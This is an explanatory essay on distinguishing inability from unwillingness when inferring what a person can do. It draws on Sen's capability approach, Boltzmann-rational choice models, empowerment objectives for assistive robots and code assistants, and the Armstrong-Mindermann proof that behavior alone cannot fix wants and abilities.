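# Telling Inability from Unwillingness When Judging What a Person Can Do

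## Why an unused option can mean two things

A person may leave an option unused because they are unable to use it or because they don't want to. Telling these two reasons apart is a problem in medicine, welfare economics, psychology, and the design of robots and software that help people. In all of these fields, someone has to judge what another person can do, often with only a record of what that person has done as evidence.

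An eighty-year-old woman lives in a two-storey house and never goes upstairs. Her knees may no longer carry her up the steps, or she may be able to climb them easily but have no reason to, since she sleeps, cooks and washes on the ground floor. A neighbor who kept a log of her movements would record the same thing in either case, however long the log ran.

The neighbor could ask her, and often should, but people do not always have the answer ready. *Listening to patients* recorded what people said while filling in a set of disability questionnaires. A man of 74 found it hard to say how much difficulty he had with several flights of stairs, because shops have escalators and he rarely met any stairs. He thought about ladders and decorating, and settled on "mild". A woman of 80, asked about walking half a mile, said that she doesn't walk and left the item blank. *The Oxford hip score* reports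 a similar problem with a questionnaire that asks hip patients whether they have been able to climb a flight of stairs. Some wrote on the form that the question did not apply, and their comments mentioned stair lifts and bungalows. Someone who lives in a bungalow may answer "no" only because they have no stairs to climb.

### Fasting and starving

The economist Amartya Sen gave the classic statement of the contrast in *The Standard of Living*, a March 1985 lecture. He imagines two people who are starving and equally undernourished. One is a woman too poor to buy food. The other is a man who could eat but refuses to for religious reasons, so he is fasting and she is not.

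In Sen's terms, a *functioning* is something a person actually is or does, such as being well nourished or cycling to work. A person's *capability set* is all the combinations of functionings open to them. *Sen's Capability Approach*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a commuter who could walk, cycle or take the bus, and takes the bus. An onlooker sees the bus ride but can't tell from it that walking and cycling were also in the commuter's capability set.

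Sen (1987) argued in *Freedom of Choice* that a shopper loses something when every option disappears except the one she was going to pick anyway, because choosing a thing when others are available differs from merely ending up with it. Standard consumer theory, which he was criticizing, counts her as exactly as well off as before. He proposed including the set of alternatives in the description of the act, so that choosing *x* from a large set S becomes *x*/S, and choosing the same *x* from a smaller set T becomes *x*/T.

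Sen was arguing about what matters in a life, and he could stipulate which of his two people was poor and which was devout. An observer sees only *x*, not S or T. If losing options can leave a person's conduct unchanged, that conduct is poor evidence of which options the person had.

Sen also described cases in which losing an unused option does affect how a person behaves. Someone who prefers *The Times* to other newspapers might stop reading it if the government banned the rest, and someone who gladly fasts with food in the house may dislike starving. But an observer will notice such a change only if the person cares about having a choice and the observer watches both before and after the loss.

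### The terms

*Ability* here means what a person would succeed in doing if they tried, in given circumstances. *The Capability Approach*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarly describes capabilities as what people can achieve "if they so choose". Ability is hard to judge because the person may never try. Circumstances also matter, since a woman who can climb with a handrail may be unable to climb without one. *Unwillingness* means not using an option one could use, because one does not want it or does not think it worth the effort.

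A person's *choice set* is the set of actions that person could have taken. The phrase is common in robotics, where engineers try to work out what people want from what they do. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, use it for all the demonstrations that a given user is capable of showing a robot, given that user's hands and skill at the joystick. The robot sees only the demonstration the user gave, so its designers have to assume what else the user could have shown it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) points out that designers can easily credit people with capabilities they lack, or overlook a bias that keeps them from noticing an option.

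A *policy* is a rule that specifies which action an agent takes in each situation, or with what probability. The woman's policy, as far as her neighbor can tell, is to stay downstairs whatever happens. A *reward function* describes what an agent wants by assigning a number to each outcome or action. These numbers represent preferences in a form that can be used in calculations, and people need not have such numbers in their heads.

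To get from wants to behavior one needs a further assumption, and the usual one in this literature is that people are *Boltzmann-rational*. They choose better options more often, though not always. If C is the choice set and r(a) is the reward of action a, the probability of choosing a is

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, r(a))}{\sum_{b \in C} \exp(\beta \, r(b))}$$

The number β, which is zero or more, measures how reliably the person picks what is best for them. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they choose the best option almost every time.

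Suppose the woman can climb the staircase, and in the formula staying down has a reward of 1, going up has a reward of 0, and β = 5. On any one occasion she goes up with probability 1/(1 + e⁵), or about one in 150. Over fifty occasions, the chance that she goes up at least once is 29 percent. Jonnavittula and Losey reach the same figure for a person who could either tilt a coffee mug or flip it over, and does not want it flipped. After fifty demonstrations, the robot has at most a 29 percent chance of having seen the flip.

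Suppose a neighbor starts with even odds between two explanations: a woman cannot climb, or she can but would rather not. If she cannot, she is certain to stay down on all fifty occasions. If she can but would rather not, the probability that she stays down on all fifty is about 71 percent. After seeing her stay down fifty times, the neighbor should therefore be about 58 percent confident that she is unable, an increase of only eight points. Even this overstates what the neighbor can learn, because in practice the neighbor knows neither β nor the rewards.

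If β is infinite, she always does what she likes best. A woman who can climb but prefers not to then stays down every time, and so does a woman whose choice set contains only staying down, so their behavior gives no evidence of which is which. Statisticians call a quantity *non-identifiable* when no amount of the given kind of data can determine it, because different values fit the data equally well. Watching for longer therefore doesn't help, and telling the two women apart requires another kind of data or an outside assumption.

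### Ability comes in degrees

So far the woman either can climb or cannot, but real cases are less clear-cut. In *Increased Difficulties in Managing Stairs in Visually Impaired Older Adults*, a survey of some 4,600 older people, 4,351 said that they managed stairs on their own, 205 that they needed help, and 23 that they could not manage stairs at all. The analysis grouped the last two together as people "having difficulties", which makes sense in a study of difficulty but would be odd in a study of what is possible. *Is there an accurate relationship between simple self-reported functional limitations* asked whether people could walk up or down a flight of stairs alone, and offered three grades of yes (without difficulty, with some, with significant difficulty) as well as "no".

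A person may leave a possible option unused because it is very difficult or painful, rather than merely disliked. Suppose the woman can get upstairs, but it takes her ten minutes and her hip hurts for the rest of the day. She would do it to escape a flood but not to fetch a book. By the definitions above, she is able and unwilling, because she would succeed if she tried but doesn't think it worth the effort. This classification is defensible, but it makes "unwilling" a poor guide to whether she would benefit from a stair lift.

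The formula has the same ambiguity. Pain lowers the reward of climbing, and as the reward falls, the probability of climbing approaches zero. Removing the climb from the choice set makes the probability exactly zero. To an observer, a low enough reward and a true impossibility look alike, and a modeler can often represent the same fact as either one.

Aguilera, Osman and Curto (2025), in *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development*, run into this problem in an example about a bicycle. They are building a simulation of homelessness policy, and they separate *conversion factors*, which determine whether a person can turn a resource into an opportunity, from *choice factors*, the needs and values that determine whether the person takes it. A disability, a legal ban or a snowy climate is a conversion factor, and its effect may be all-or-nothing or probabilistic.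 But they first describe snow as making cycling impossible, and later as a hazard that a thrill-seeker might ride through for the adventure. Whether snow limits what people can do or only what they want to do seems to depend on how deep it is and on who is judging.

### Two errors a helper can make

Someone who wants to help the woman, whether a daughter, a nurse or a machine, can go wrong in two ways.

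The helper may mistake inability for disinterest. Then nobody installs a second handrail or a stair lift, and the woman still can't get upstairs. In Sen's example, the same mistake would be to assume that the starving woman is fasting and therefore not offer her food. The error is often hard to notice because the woman at the stairs keeps staying downstairs, as the helper expected. She may not complain, either. Sen (1987) describes a disabled man who has come to terms with his condition and takes pleasure in small mercies, so an observer can't tell from his mood or his wishes how little he can move about. A machine that learns from people can do worse than fail to help. If it assumes that a clumsy user could have held the cup level, it will infer from the spilled coffee that the user wants coffee spilled, and will then spill more on the user's behalf.

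Or the helper may mistake a lack of interest for inability. The woman then gets a stair lift she never wanted, along with the expense and the building work, and her daughter may no longer let her carry the laundry. The faster gets a plate of food pushed at him. Lost practice may also do harm more slowly. *Association between stairs in the home and instrumental activities of daily living* notes that stairs are a barrier for many disabled people, but suggests that they may help older people without disabilities stay active and keep abilities that would otherwise decline with age. The researchers present this as a hypothesis to test and knew of no earlier study that had looked at the home environment in this way, so for now it is a plausible worry. If it is right, a person whom others wrongly treat as unable to climb stairs may stop climbing them and, after some years, lose the ability.

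Which error is worse depends on the kind of help. Offering someone an arm on the stairs takes little effort, and a person who does not need it can say no. Rebuilding a house is harder to undo. The neighbor in the calculation above is 58 percent sure that the woman cannot climb. If both errors were equally bad, that would be enough to justify installing the lift, but in about 42 of 100 such cases the person could in fact climb. When the odds are this close, it is often better to find out more than to act on a best guess.

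### Helping without knowing the goal

One proposal for AI assistants seems at first to avoid this problem. The assistant would increase a person's control over what happens, rather than learn what the person wants and provide it. Researchers call such control *empowerment* and measure it in bits. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) describes a robot that neither knows nor forms beliefs about anyone's actual goals, partly on the grounds that human goals change and are non-identifiable. The robot considers a wide range of goals a person might have and tries to keep many of them within reach.

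Such a robot needs to know whether the woman would get upstairs if she wanted to, but not whether she wants to. For this, Heitzig and Potham use a *goal-conditioned policy*, a model of how a person would act for each goal they might have. If the model predicts that she will climb the stairs whenever her goal is upstairs, the upper floor already counts as within her reach, and a lift adds little. If it predicts that she will try and fail, the lift adds a great deal. But if someone fits the model to a log of her days, the log may include no day on which she wanted to be upstairs, which leaves it unclear whether she couldn't climb the stairs or just didn't want to. An earlier paper on the same idea, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), gives the robot a simple model of human decision making and focuses on giving the robot the right incentives.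 A model can be good enough for that purpose and still be wrong about whether a particular woman can climb the stairs.

Researchers in several fields have studied this ambiguity, often without reading one another's work. Theorists have proved which questions behavior alone cannot settle, and roboticists have measured what happens when a machine assumes the wrong choice set. Psychologists have tested how infants, animals and adults tell someone who cannot act from someone who will not. They have also studied *learned helplessness*, a failure to act, even when action would work, after experiencing events one could not control. Other experimenters pay people to try, or make them try. Philosophers and economists argue about *adaptive preferences*, which people form or lower because they have few options, while survey researchers try to estimate what people could have done from what those people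 report. Some robots gather the missing evidence with a *probe*, an action or request meant to find out what a person can do.

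## What empowerment formulas assume about a person's abilities

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed empowerment as a measure of control in 2005, and for years researchers used it mainly to give artificial agents something to pursue when they had no task. Later work applies it to people. Computing a person's empowerment requires a description of what the person can do. Some designers assume this description, some take it from records of the person's behavior, and others take it from a model of how people pursue goals. That choice affects whether the computed empowerment differs between a person who cannot use an option and a person who does not want it.

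### Measuring control in bits

The formula builds on *mutual information*, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Uncertainty here means *entropy*, written H and counted in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an even choice among four things has 2. For an action A and the state S that follows it,

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

H(S) is the uncertainty about the outcome before one knows the action, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains after. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether a lamp switch goes up or down. The mutual information between switch and lamp is 1 bit if the switch works and zero if the wire is broken.

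Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action. Someone who always leaves the switch up gets zero bits even though the switch works. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv removed this dependence by taking the highest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce. Communication engineers call this maximum the *channel capacity*. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, write the empowerment of a state s as

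$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A_T \mid s)} I(A_T ; S_T \mid s)$$

where A<sub>T</sub> is a sequence of T actions and S<sub>T</sub> is the state at the end of it. The environment is the channel: actions go in and states come out. The distribution p that gives the maximum is only a device for the calculation, and nobody has to behave that way. The agent also fixes the whole sequence in advance, without reacting to what happens along the way.

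Empowerment formulas take a maximum over the ways a person could choose actions, so the person's wants don't affect the result. The formulas represent ability as a list of actions and the probability that each action leads to each state. Whoever does the calculation has to supply both.

Suppose a person stands in a hallway with four doors, each leading to a different room, and has to enter one. The person goes through doors 1 and 2 equally often and never uses doors 3 and 4. If the person can open all four, the capacity is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If doors 3 and 4 are too heavy to open, the capacity is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A record of the person's movements would be the same in both cases, as it was for the woman who stays downstairs. So one has to know whether the person can open doors 3 and 4 before calculating the capacity.

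This is less of a problem when the agent is a program. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) equates empowerment with the number of skills an agent can carry out from a given state, and agents that maximized it built a house in the game Crafter. Such an agent can find out what it is able to do by trying as often as necessary, but a helper can't make an eighty-year-old try the stairs over and over to find out whether they can climb them.

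### Treating every action as available

Du and colleagues wanted a robot that could help people without guessing their goals, since a robot that guesses wrong may get in the way. They gave the robot its usual reward, for things such as avoiding collisions, and added a bonus for the person's empowerment:

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c \cdot \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

They illustrate the idea with a robot that operates four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and door D leads to the same place as door C. Opening A or D would add nothing, so the robot opens B and C. This is the right decision, but the robot can make it only because someone has already told it the person's size.

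In Du and colleagues' first experiment, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person on a grid, and a robot could move the blocks. The robot estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 random trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of different end states. The researchers built in the assumption that the person could step into any free neighboring cell. When blocks surrounded the person on all four sides, the robot helped the person reach the goal in all 100 trials, in 4.8 steps on average.

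A rival robot inferred the goal from the person's moves. When it had only two candidate goals and one of them was right, it also succeeded every time and was faster, at 2.57 steps. Its success rate fell to 55 percent when the true goal was missing from its two candidates, and to 50 percent when every cell was a candidate. In the failures, the robot had put a block on the goal. The person then waited beside the block and made no more moves for the robot to learn from.

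For their second experiment, Du and colleagues recruited 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. A learning program, the copilot, shared the controls. One can't count end states in a game with continuous motion, so they used a rough substitute for empowerment, simulating ten runs of random actions from each position and measuring how widely the final positions varied. When the copilot was trained with this measure as a bonus, players landed successfully 33 percent of the time, against 17 percent without it. This copilot mostly steadied the craft, and some players noticed that they had less sideways control. If the bonus was too large, the copilot hovered and kept players from landing.

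This is decent evidence that the bonus helped people fly, but we can learn little from it about judging ability, because every player could press every key. The bonus was also the same for a novice as for an expert when the craft had the same position and speed.

Estimating ability from random actions can overstate it, by assuming the person can perform every action on the list, or understate it, by ignoring skill. The lander has six possible actions, so random choices would produce a particular sequence of ten about once in 60 million attempts, while a good pilot might produce it at will.

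The spread of end states can also rise when the number of options falls. Suppose the four rooms are 1, 2, 3 and 4 meters along the hallway, and the simulated person picks a door at random. The variance of the final position is 1.25. If a robot locks the two middle doors, the variance rises to 2.25, so the score goes up although the person has lost half of the rooms. Du and colleagues describe their substitute as coarse and leave a study of its properties to later work.

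### Counting only what the person does

Four years later, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, dropped the maximum from the definition. Their *effective empowerment* is the mutual information between a person's actions and later states when the person behaves as they actually do:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} \, I(A_t ; S^{+} \mid s_t)\right]$$

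A<sub>t</sub> is the person's action at time t, and S⁺ is the state a random number of steps later. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes the near future count for more.

The main reason for the change is practical, since a robot can collect examples of what a person does now but not of what the person would do under a more powerful policy. Myers and colleagues also see an advantage in having the robot help people reach the states they head for, rather than every possible state. A robot that gave all states equal attention might spend its time clearing a path to a cupboard the person never opens.

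The hallway involves a single choice, so only one term of the sum is needed. The person uses doors 1 and 2 equally often, so the entropy of the outcome is 1 bit, and knowing which door they chose leaves no uncertainty about the outcome. Effective empowerment is therefore 1 bit, whether doors 3 and 4 are too heavy or merely lead to rooms the person doesn't care for.

Suppose a robot locks doors 3 and 4. Effective empowerment remains 1 bit, so by this measure the person has lost nothing. But if the person could have opened all four doors, their capacity has fallen from 2 bits to 1. Occasional use of the locked doors makes only a small difference. If the person had gone through doors 3 and 4 once each in a hundred visits, effective empowerment would have been 1.14 bits, and locking both doors would have lowered it by 0.14 bits, compared with the full bit lost in capacity.

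Effective empowerment works better when a robot makes an option easier. If the robot fixes a heavy door and the person starts using three doors equally often, the score rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A robot that learns by trial and error, like the one in this work, could then discover that the repair was worthwhile. But if the person ignores the door after the repair, the score doesn't change. The person may never have wanted to enter the room, or the door may still be too heavy.

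To estimate effective empowerment, Myers and colleagues train two predictors of future states, only one of which receives the person's current action as input. The robot earns a reward when this input improves the prediction, and it learns to bring about situations where that happens often.

They tested the method on a version of the grid with movable blocks. With two blocks, their robot eventually did as well as the one from Du and colleagues, though it took longer to learn. With five, seven or ten blocks, it did much better, while Du and colleagues' robot did worse than one acting at random. They also tested the method in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. A program that had learned by imitation played the human cook. The table gives the average scores.

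| Kitchen layout | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | Spread of random end states | Random robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The scores are good evidence for effective empowerment as a training signal. But no real people took part, and the simulated person on the grid always had a goal to reach. Neither test included someone who could use a part of the environment but consistently chose not to, so neither could reveal the problem with the unused doors.

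*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies effective empowerment to an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. The mutual information between a person's next words and the later text can't exceed the entropy of the next words, so if those words are easy to predict, writing them gives the person little influence over the final program. The researchers therefore train the assistant to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

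The training procedure cuts an existing program at a random point. It then keeps the longest continuation to which a language model gives a high enough probability:

$$P(\text{continuation} \mid \text{text so far}) > 2^{-\eta}$$

The designers set the threshold by choosing a number, η. The larger η is, the less predictable a continuation has to be. The procedure needs no record of which suggestions people accept, because Ellis and colleagues assume that a programmer would have accepted any text the programmer went on to write. In practice, a language model also wrote the programs, one for each of 4,138 competition problems.

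That assumption leaves out why a piece of text is predictable. The assistant finishes a routine loop both for an expert who finds it tedious and has no reason to write it differently, and for a beginner who knows no other way to write it and may want the practice.

One version of the assistant more than doubled the share of problems solved compared with the strongest alternative, in a test on 554 problems with a language model simulating the programmer. Ellis and colleagues then ran a study with 18 people. Each participant worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. The comparison assistant was an untrained model whose suggestions stopped after 20 tokens (words or parts of words).

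Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would prefer to use the empowerment assistant. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, a margin that could easily be chance (p = 0.24). Participants accepted 8.1 percent of its suggestions and 6.2 percent of the other assistant's. They also later deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion, 9.6 compared with 12.9.

The preference is probably real, but its cause is uncertain. The empowerment assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, averaging 44 characters, while the other made about 333 that were nearly twice as long. People may have preferred the empowerment assistant because it interrupted them less. The study also used a loose threshold. At η = 4, a continuation needed a probability of only about 6 percent to count as predictable, compared with 80 percent in the simulated tests. The study did not measure whether participants could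 have written the suggested code themselves or would have liked to.

### When all rewards are equally likely

Myers and colleagues also prove a theorem about when raising effective empowerment helps people get what they want:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}} \le \frac{\beta}{e} \, J$$

J is the average reward the person obtains, on a scale from 0 to 1, and e is the constant equal to about 2.718. The person is Boltzmann-rational with parameter β. Rearranging the inequality shows that J is at least (e/β) times the square root of effective empowerment, so raising effective empowerment raises this lower bound.

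The proof has two main steps. The first treats the person's wants as the only link between their actions and the states they end up in over the long run, so those states can't carry more information about the actions than the wants do. The second uses the Boltzmann formula to connect that information to reward. A person's actions reveal a lot about their wants only if the actions are far from random, and a Boltzmann-rational person acts far from randomly only when doing so brings reward. Strongly patterned behavior is thus a sign that the person is obtaining reward. The floor is lower when β is large, because a very reliable chooser shows a strong pattern even when the rewards differ only slightly.

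The theorem holds when the robot plans over a long enough horizon and every state is reachable in principle. It also assumes *skill coverage*, which means that every possible assignment of rewards to states is equally likely. In the hallway example, every way of dividing 100 points among the four rooms would be equally likely. Each room would then have a one-in-four chance of being the favorite, and all four would be worth the same on average.

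Suppose the person's wants change in this way before every visit. A person who can open all the doors will use each one a quarter of the time in the long run, whatever β is. The chance that such a person avoids doors 3 and 4 for fifty visits in a row is (1/2)⁵⁰, or about one in a million billion. An observer who accepts skill coverage and sees this happen should be practically certain that the person can't open those doors.

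The neighbor who watched the woman stay downstairs fifty times could get no further than 58 percent. The observer in the hallway has no better evidence than the neighbor had, but before the observation starts, skill coverage has already ruled out the possibility that the person can open the doors and consistently prefers not to.

Under skill coverage, effective empowerment falls when doors are locked. For a perfectly rational person who can open all four doors, it drops from 2 bits to 1 when the robot locks two of them. The person's average reward also drops, from 0.52 to 0.375 if the rewards of the four rooms add up to 1. So the measure and the person's interests agree as long as the assumption is true. They diverge for a person with lasting dislikes, because the robot assigns no value to the doors that person leaves unused, whether or not the person could open them.

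One can also read the assumption as being about a population. Individuals may then have steady tastes, as long as for everyone who dislikes rooms 3 and 4 there is someone else who dislikes rooms 1 and 2. This is easier to believe but still false of many real options. Most people in an apartment building can walk into the boiler room, but hardly any want to. The theorem's guarantee would also apply only to the average over the population, not to any particular resident.

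Myers and colleagues note that the argument can work for other distributions of rewards if one adds a correction favoring the states people are more likely to want. Someone would then have to find out which states those are, which weakens the claim that the method needs no information about goals.

### Modeling what the person would do for each goal

Heitzig and Potham define power in terms of goals a person might have, whether or not the person has them. A goal g is a set of states, such as all the states in which the person is in room 3. The person's *goal-attainment capability* for g is the discounted probability that they would reach it if it were their goal:

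$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ satisfies } g \\ \gamma_h \, \mathbb{E}[C_g(s')] & \text{if it does not and } s \text{ is not final} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here s′ is the next state, γ<sub>h</sub> is a discount factor slightly below 1, and the expected value depends on the goal-conditioned policy, the model of how the person would act with goal g. The person's individual power adds up these capabilities over all possible goals:

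$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from a list of requirements. For instance, adding a goal that the person can't reach must leave their power unchanged, and their power over two unrelated matters must equal the sum of their power over each. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes must also count as more powerful than one who can choose between two coin tosses, which requires ζ to be greater than 1. They suggest ζ = 2.

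A person who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power. If the four rooms are the goals and we ignore discounting, someone who can open every door has 2 bits and someone who can open only two has 1 bit. Locking doors 3 and 4 reduces the able person's power by 1 bit, even if they have never used those doors. In this respect the measure behaves like channel capacity. Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is at least as large as the channel capacity if the person is fully rational, each outcome is a goal, and ζ = 1.

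The connection no longer holds when the model allows for mistakes, because mistakes lower individual power but do not affect capacity. Suppose a person can open all four doors and is Boltzmann-rational with β = 2, where reaching the intended room is worth 1 and any other room 0. They reach the intended room 71 percent of the time and, with ζ = 2, have 1.02 bits of power. A person who can open only two doors but never makes a mistake has 1 bit. The formula gives these two people almost the same score, though the first is careless and might benefit from a sign on each door, while the second lacks strength and might benefit from a lighter door.

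The assumed β also affects how many options the robot offers. If the robot can offer a menu in which every item fulfills a different goal, the best number of items is about (e<sup>β</sup> − 1)/(ζ − 1). With ζ = 2, that is about 6 for someone with β = 2 and about 19 for someone with β = 3. A designer who underestimates a person's reliability will therefore build a robot that withholds options the person could have handled.

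All of this depends on the goal-conditioned policy, which Heitzig and Potham treat as given. They sketch one possible version, in which a person sometimes follows habit and sometimes chooses Boltzmann-rationally, and they mention that β might be estimated from observation. Someone fitting such a model to the hallway log could explain doors 3 and 4 in at least three ways. The doors may be heavy, the person may habitually use the other two, or the person may not want what is behind them. In the formula, heavy doors reduce the person's power, and so does a habit of walking past room 3 even when it is the goal. A lack of interest leaves the person's power at 2 bits.

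A modeler who can't decide might enter a probability instead. Suppose there is a 50% chance that both doors are too heavy and a 50% chance that both are easy to open. Entering 0.5 as the capability for rooms 3 and 4 gives log₂ 2.5, or 1.32 bits. Calculating the power separately for each case and averaging gives 1.5 bits. The first figure is lower because the formula penalizes unreliable outcomes, and it treats a capability of 0.5 the same way whether the person succeeds half the time or the modeler doesn't know if they can succeed.

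Mistakes about one person can affect others too. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, found in simulations that a robot maximizing one person's empowerment can greatly reduce another person's influence and rewards. Heitzig and Potham try to prevent this by combining everyone's power into a total that favors those who have least:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

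With ξ = 1, raising someone from 1 bit to 2 lowers the sum inside the logarithm by 1/4, and raising them from 2 bits to 3 lowers it by 1/8. If the robot mistakes an uninterested person for an unable one, and so credits them with 1 bit when they have 2, it will value an extra bit for that person twice as highly as it should. The robot may then help someone who has no use for the help before it helps a person who really can't open the doors.

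The experimental evidence for this approach is still slight. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, a locked door separated a simulated person from the rest of a small grid. The robot had no information about where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. The simulation already specified that the person couldn't open the door, so the robot did not have to work that out.

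Heitzig and Potham have announced a companion paper on estimating their measures at scale and testing them. They also call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach, and warn that an inaccurate model could lead to "wishful thinking", particularly about human behavior. Fitting the goal-conditioned policy to more records of what people do is limited as a safeguard, because behavior alone provably does not determine both what people want and how well they can pursue it.

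## Proofs that behavior alone does not reveal ability

An explanation of a person's behavior has to specify both what the person wants and how well they can act on those wants. Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning* try to infer the wants from the behavior, usually by assuming that people are close to rational. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that without this assumption, a person's behavior does not rule out any set of wants.

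### Any behavior fits any wants

Armstrong and Mindermann give their observer every advantage. The observer knows how the environment works and knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up, so further watching would add nothing. The policy π is the output of a planner p applied to a reward function R:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

The planner p is everything that turns what a person wants into what they do, including skill, limits, habits and biases. The observer must infer both p and the reward R from the policy π.

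According to the theorem, for any policy and any reward function there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that returns that policy whatever reward function it receives. So the woman who never goes upstairs may like the ground floor best, or she may long to go up but have a planner that keeps her downstairs.

A helper who acts on the wrong reward function can do harm. *Regret* is the gap between the reward a helper could have obtained for the person and the reward it does obtain. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved for agents with corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy π the helper follows, there is some reward function for which

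$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R) \ge \frac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R'} \text{Reg}(\pi', R')$$

The argument uses the reward function that allows the largest possible regret, together with its negative. The helper loses under one whatever it gains under the other, so its two regrets add up to the difference between the best and worst results, and at least one regret must be half that difference or more. For example, if a helper must press one of two buttons, worth 1 and −1 to the person, pressing the wrong one gives a regret of 2. A helper that can't tell the buttons apart can toss a coin, for an average regret of 1, and no other strategy has a better worst case. The bound applies to a helper that knows nothing about what the person wants, so it is a poor guide to how badly a typical helper would do.

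### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

A planner that ignores its input looks contrived, and scientists usually reject contrived explanations in favor of simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this remedy by measuring the simplicity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its *Kolmogorov complexity*. They describe three pairs of planner and reward function that are degenerate, meaning that they fit the behavior without explaining it:

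- The *indifferent planner* returns π whatever the person wants. Its partner is a reward function that is zero everywhere.
- The *greedy planner* takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Its partner gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person actually does in each situation and 0 to everything else.
- The *anti-greedy planner* takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Its partner gives −1 to whatever the person actually does and 0 to everything else.

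Applying a planner to its reward function yields the policy, so no pair that fits the policy can be much shorter than the shortest program for it. Each of the three degenerate pairs consists of that program plus a few lines of code, so all three are among the shortest explanations of the policy.

If a planner and a reward function fit a person's behavior, the negative of that reward function fits it too when paired with a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward function it is given. The second description adds only two minus signs, so an account in which a woman sensibly pursues what she likes is about as short as one in which she unfailingly pursues what she hates.

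The simplicity argument is only partly formal, because program length depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the true explanation is the single character "0" and every other explanation is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the operations that build the degenerate pairs add at most a constant c to the length. They leave it to intuition how small c should be. In ordinary programming languages these operations take a line or two, and designing a language around the true explanation would require already knowing it. Still, even a small constant can matter, because the usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit. A gap of 10 bits means odds of 1,024 to 1, and those odds would come from the choice of language, not from evidence about the person.

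Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation is longer than the degenerate ones, but they offer this only as a conjecture. A full account of a person has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments about what is rational also differ between cultures, and one person's judgment can change during a conversation. Nobody has found a simple rule for deriving a person's wants from their behavior, despite a long search.

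This evidence shows that the true explanation is long, but human behavior is complicated too. The shortest program that generates the behavior might well work through the person's real wants and limits, in which case a preference for simplicity would favor the true explanation. But the true explanation also includes how far each action falls short of the best one, which the indifferent planner with its zero reward doesn't need. Unless some short rule can extract these shortfalls from the behavior, storing them takes extra length. This is a reason to lean toward the conjecture but falls well short of proving it, and the sign-reversal result holds whether or not the conjecture is true.

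Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the indifferent planner still does well if the measure includes both running time and length. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but one could get around it by using the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy planner in the rest.

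### The same ambiguity for ability

Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about preferences and did not apply the theorem to ability, but we can derive a similar result for ability from their definitions, as follows.

A goal-conditioned policy is a planner that receives goals instead of reward functions. Computing Heitzig and Potham's goal-counting measure of power requires knowing what this planner would do for every goal, but behavior reveals only what it does for the goal the person actually has. For example, suppose a person in the hallway with four doors from earlier always enters room 1. The table shows which room each of three people would enter for each goal, and how much power each has, ignoring discounting.

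| Planner | Wants room 1 | Wants room 2 | Wants room 3 | Wants room 4 | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Can open only doors 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Greedy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 bits |

If all three people want room 1, they behave identically forever. But the person with the indifferent planner would end up there whatever they wanted, so they control nothing, while the person with the greedy planner can go anywhere.

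There are 4⁴ = 256 ways to fill in a row of this table. Suppose an observer sees the person enter room 1 every day but does not know which room the person wants. The observer can rule out only the 81 rows in which no goal leads to room 1, which leaves 175. Some of the remaining rows describe a person who never gets what they want. The anti-greedy planner is an example, and the formula gives it log₂ 0, or minus infinity.

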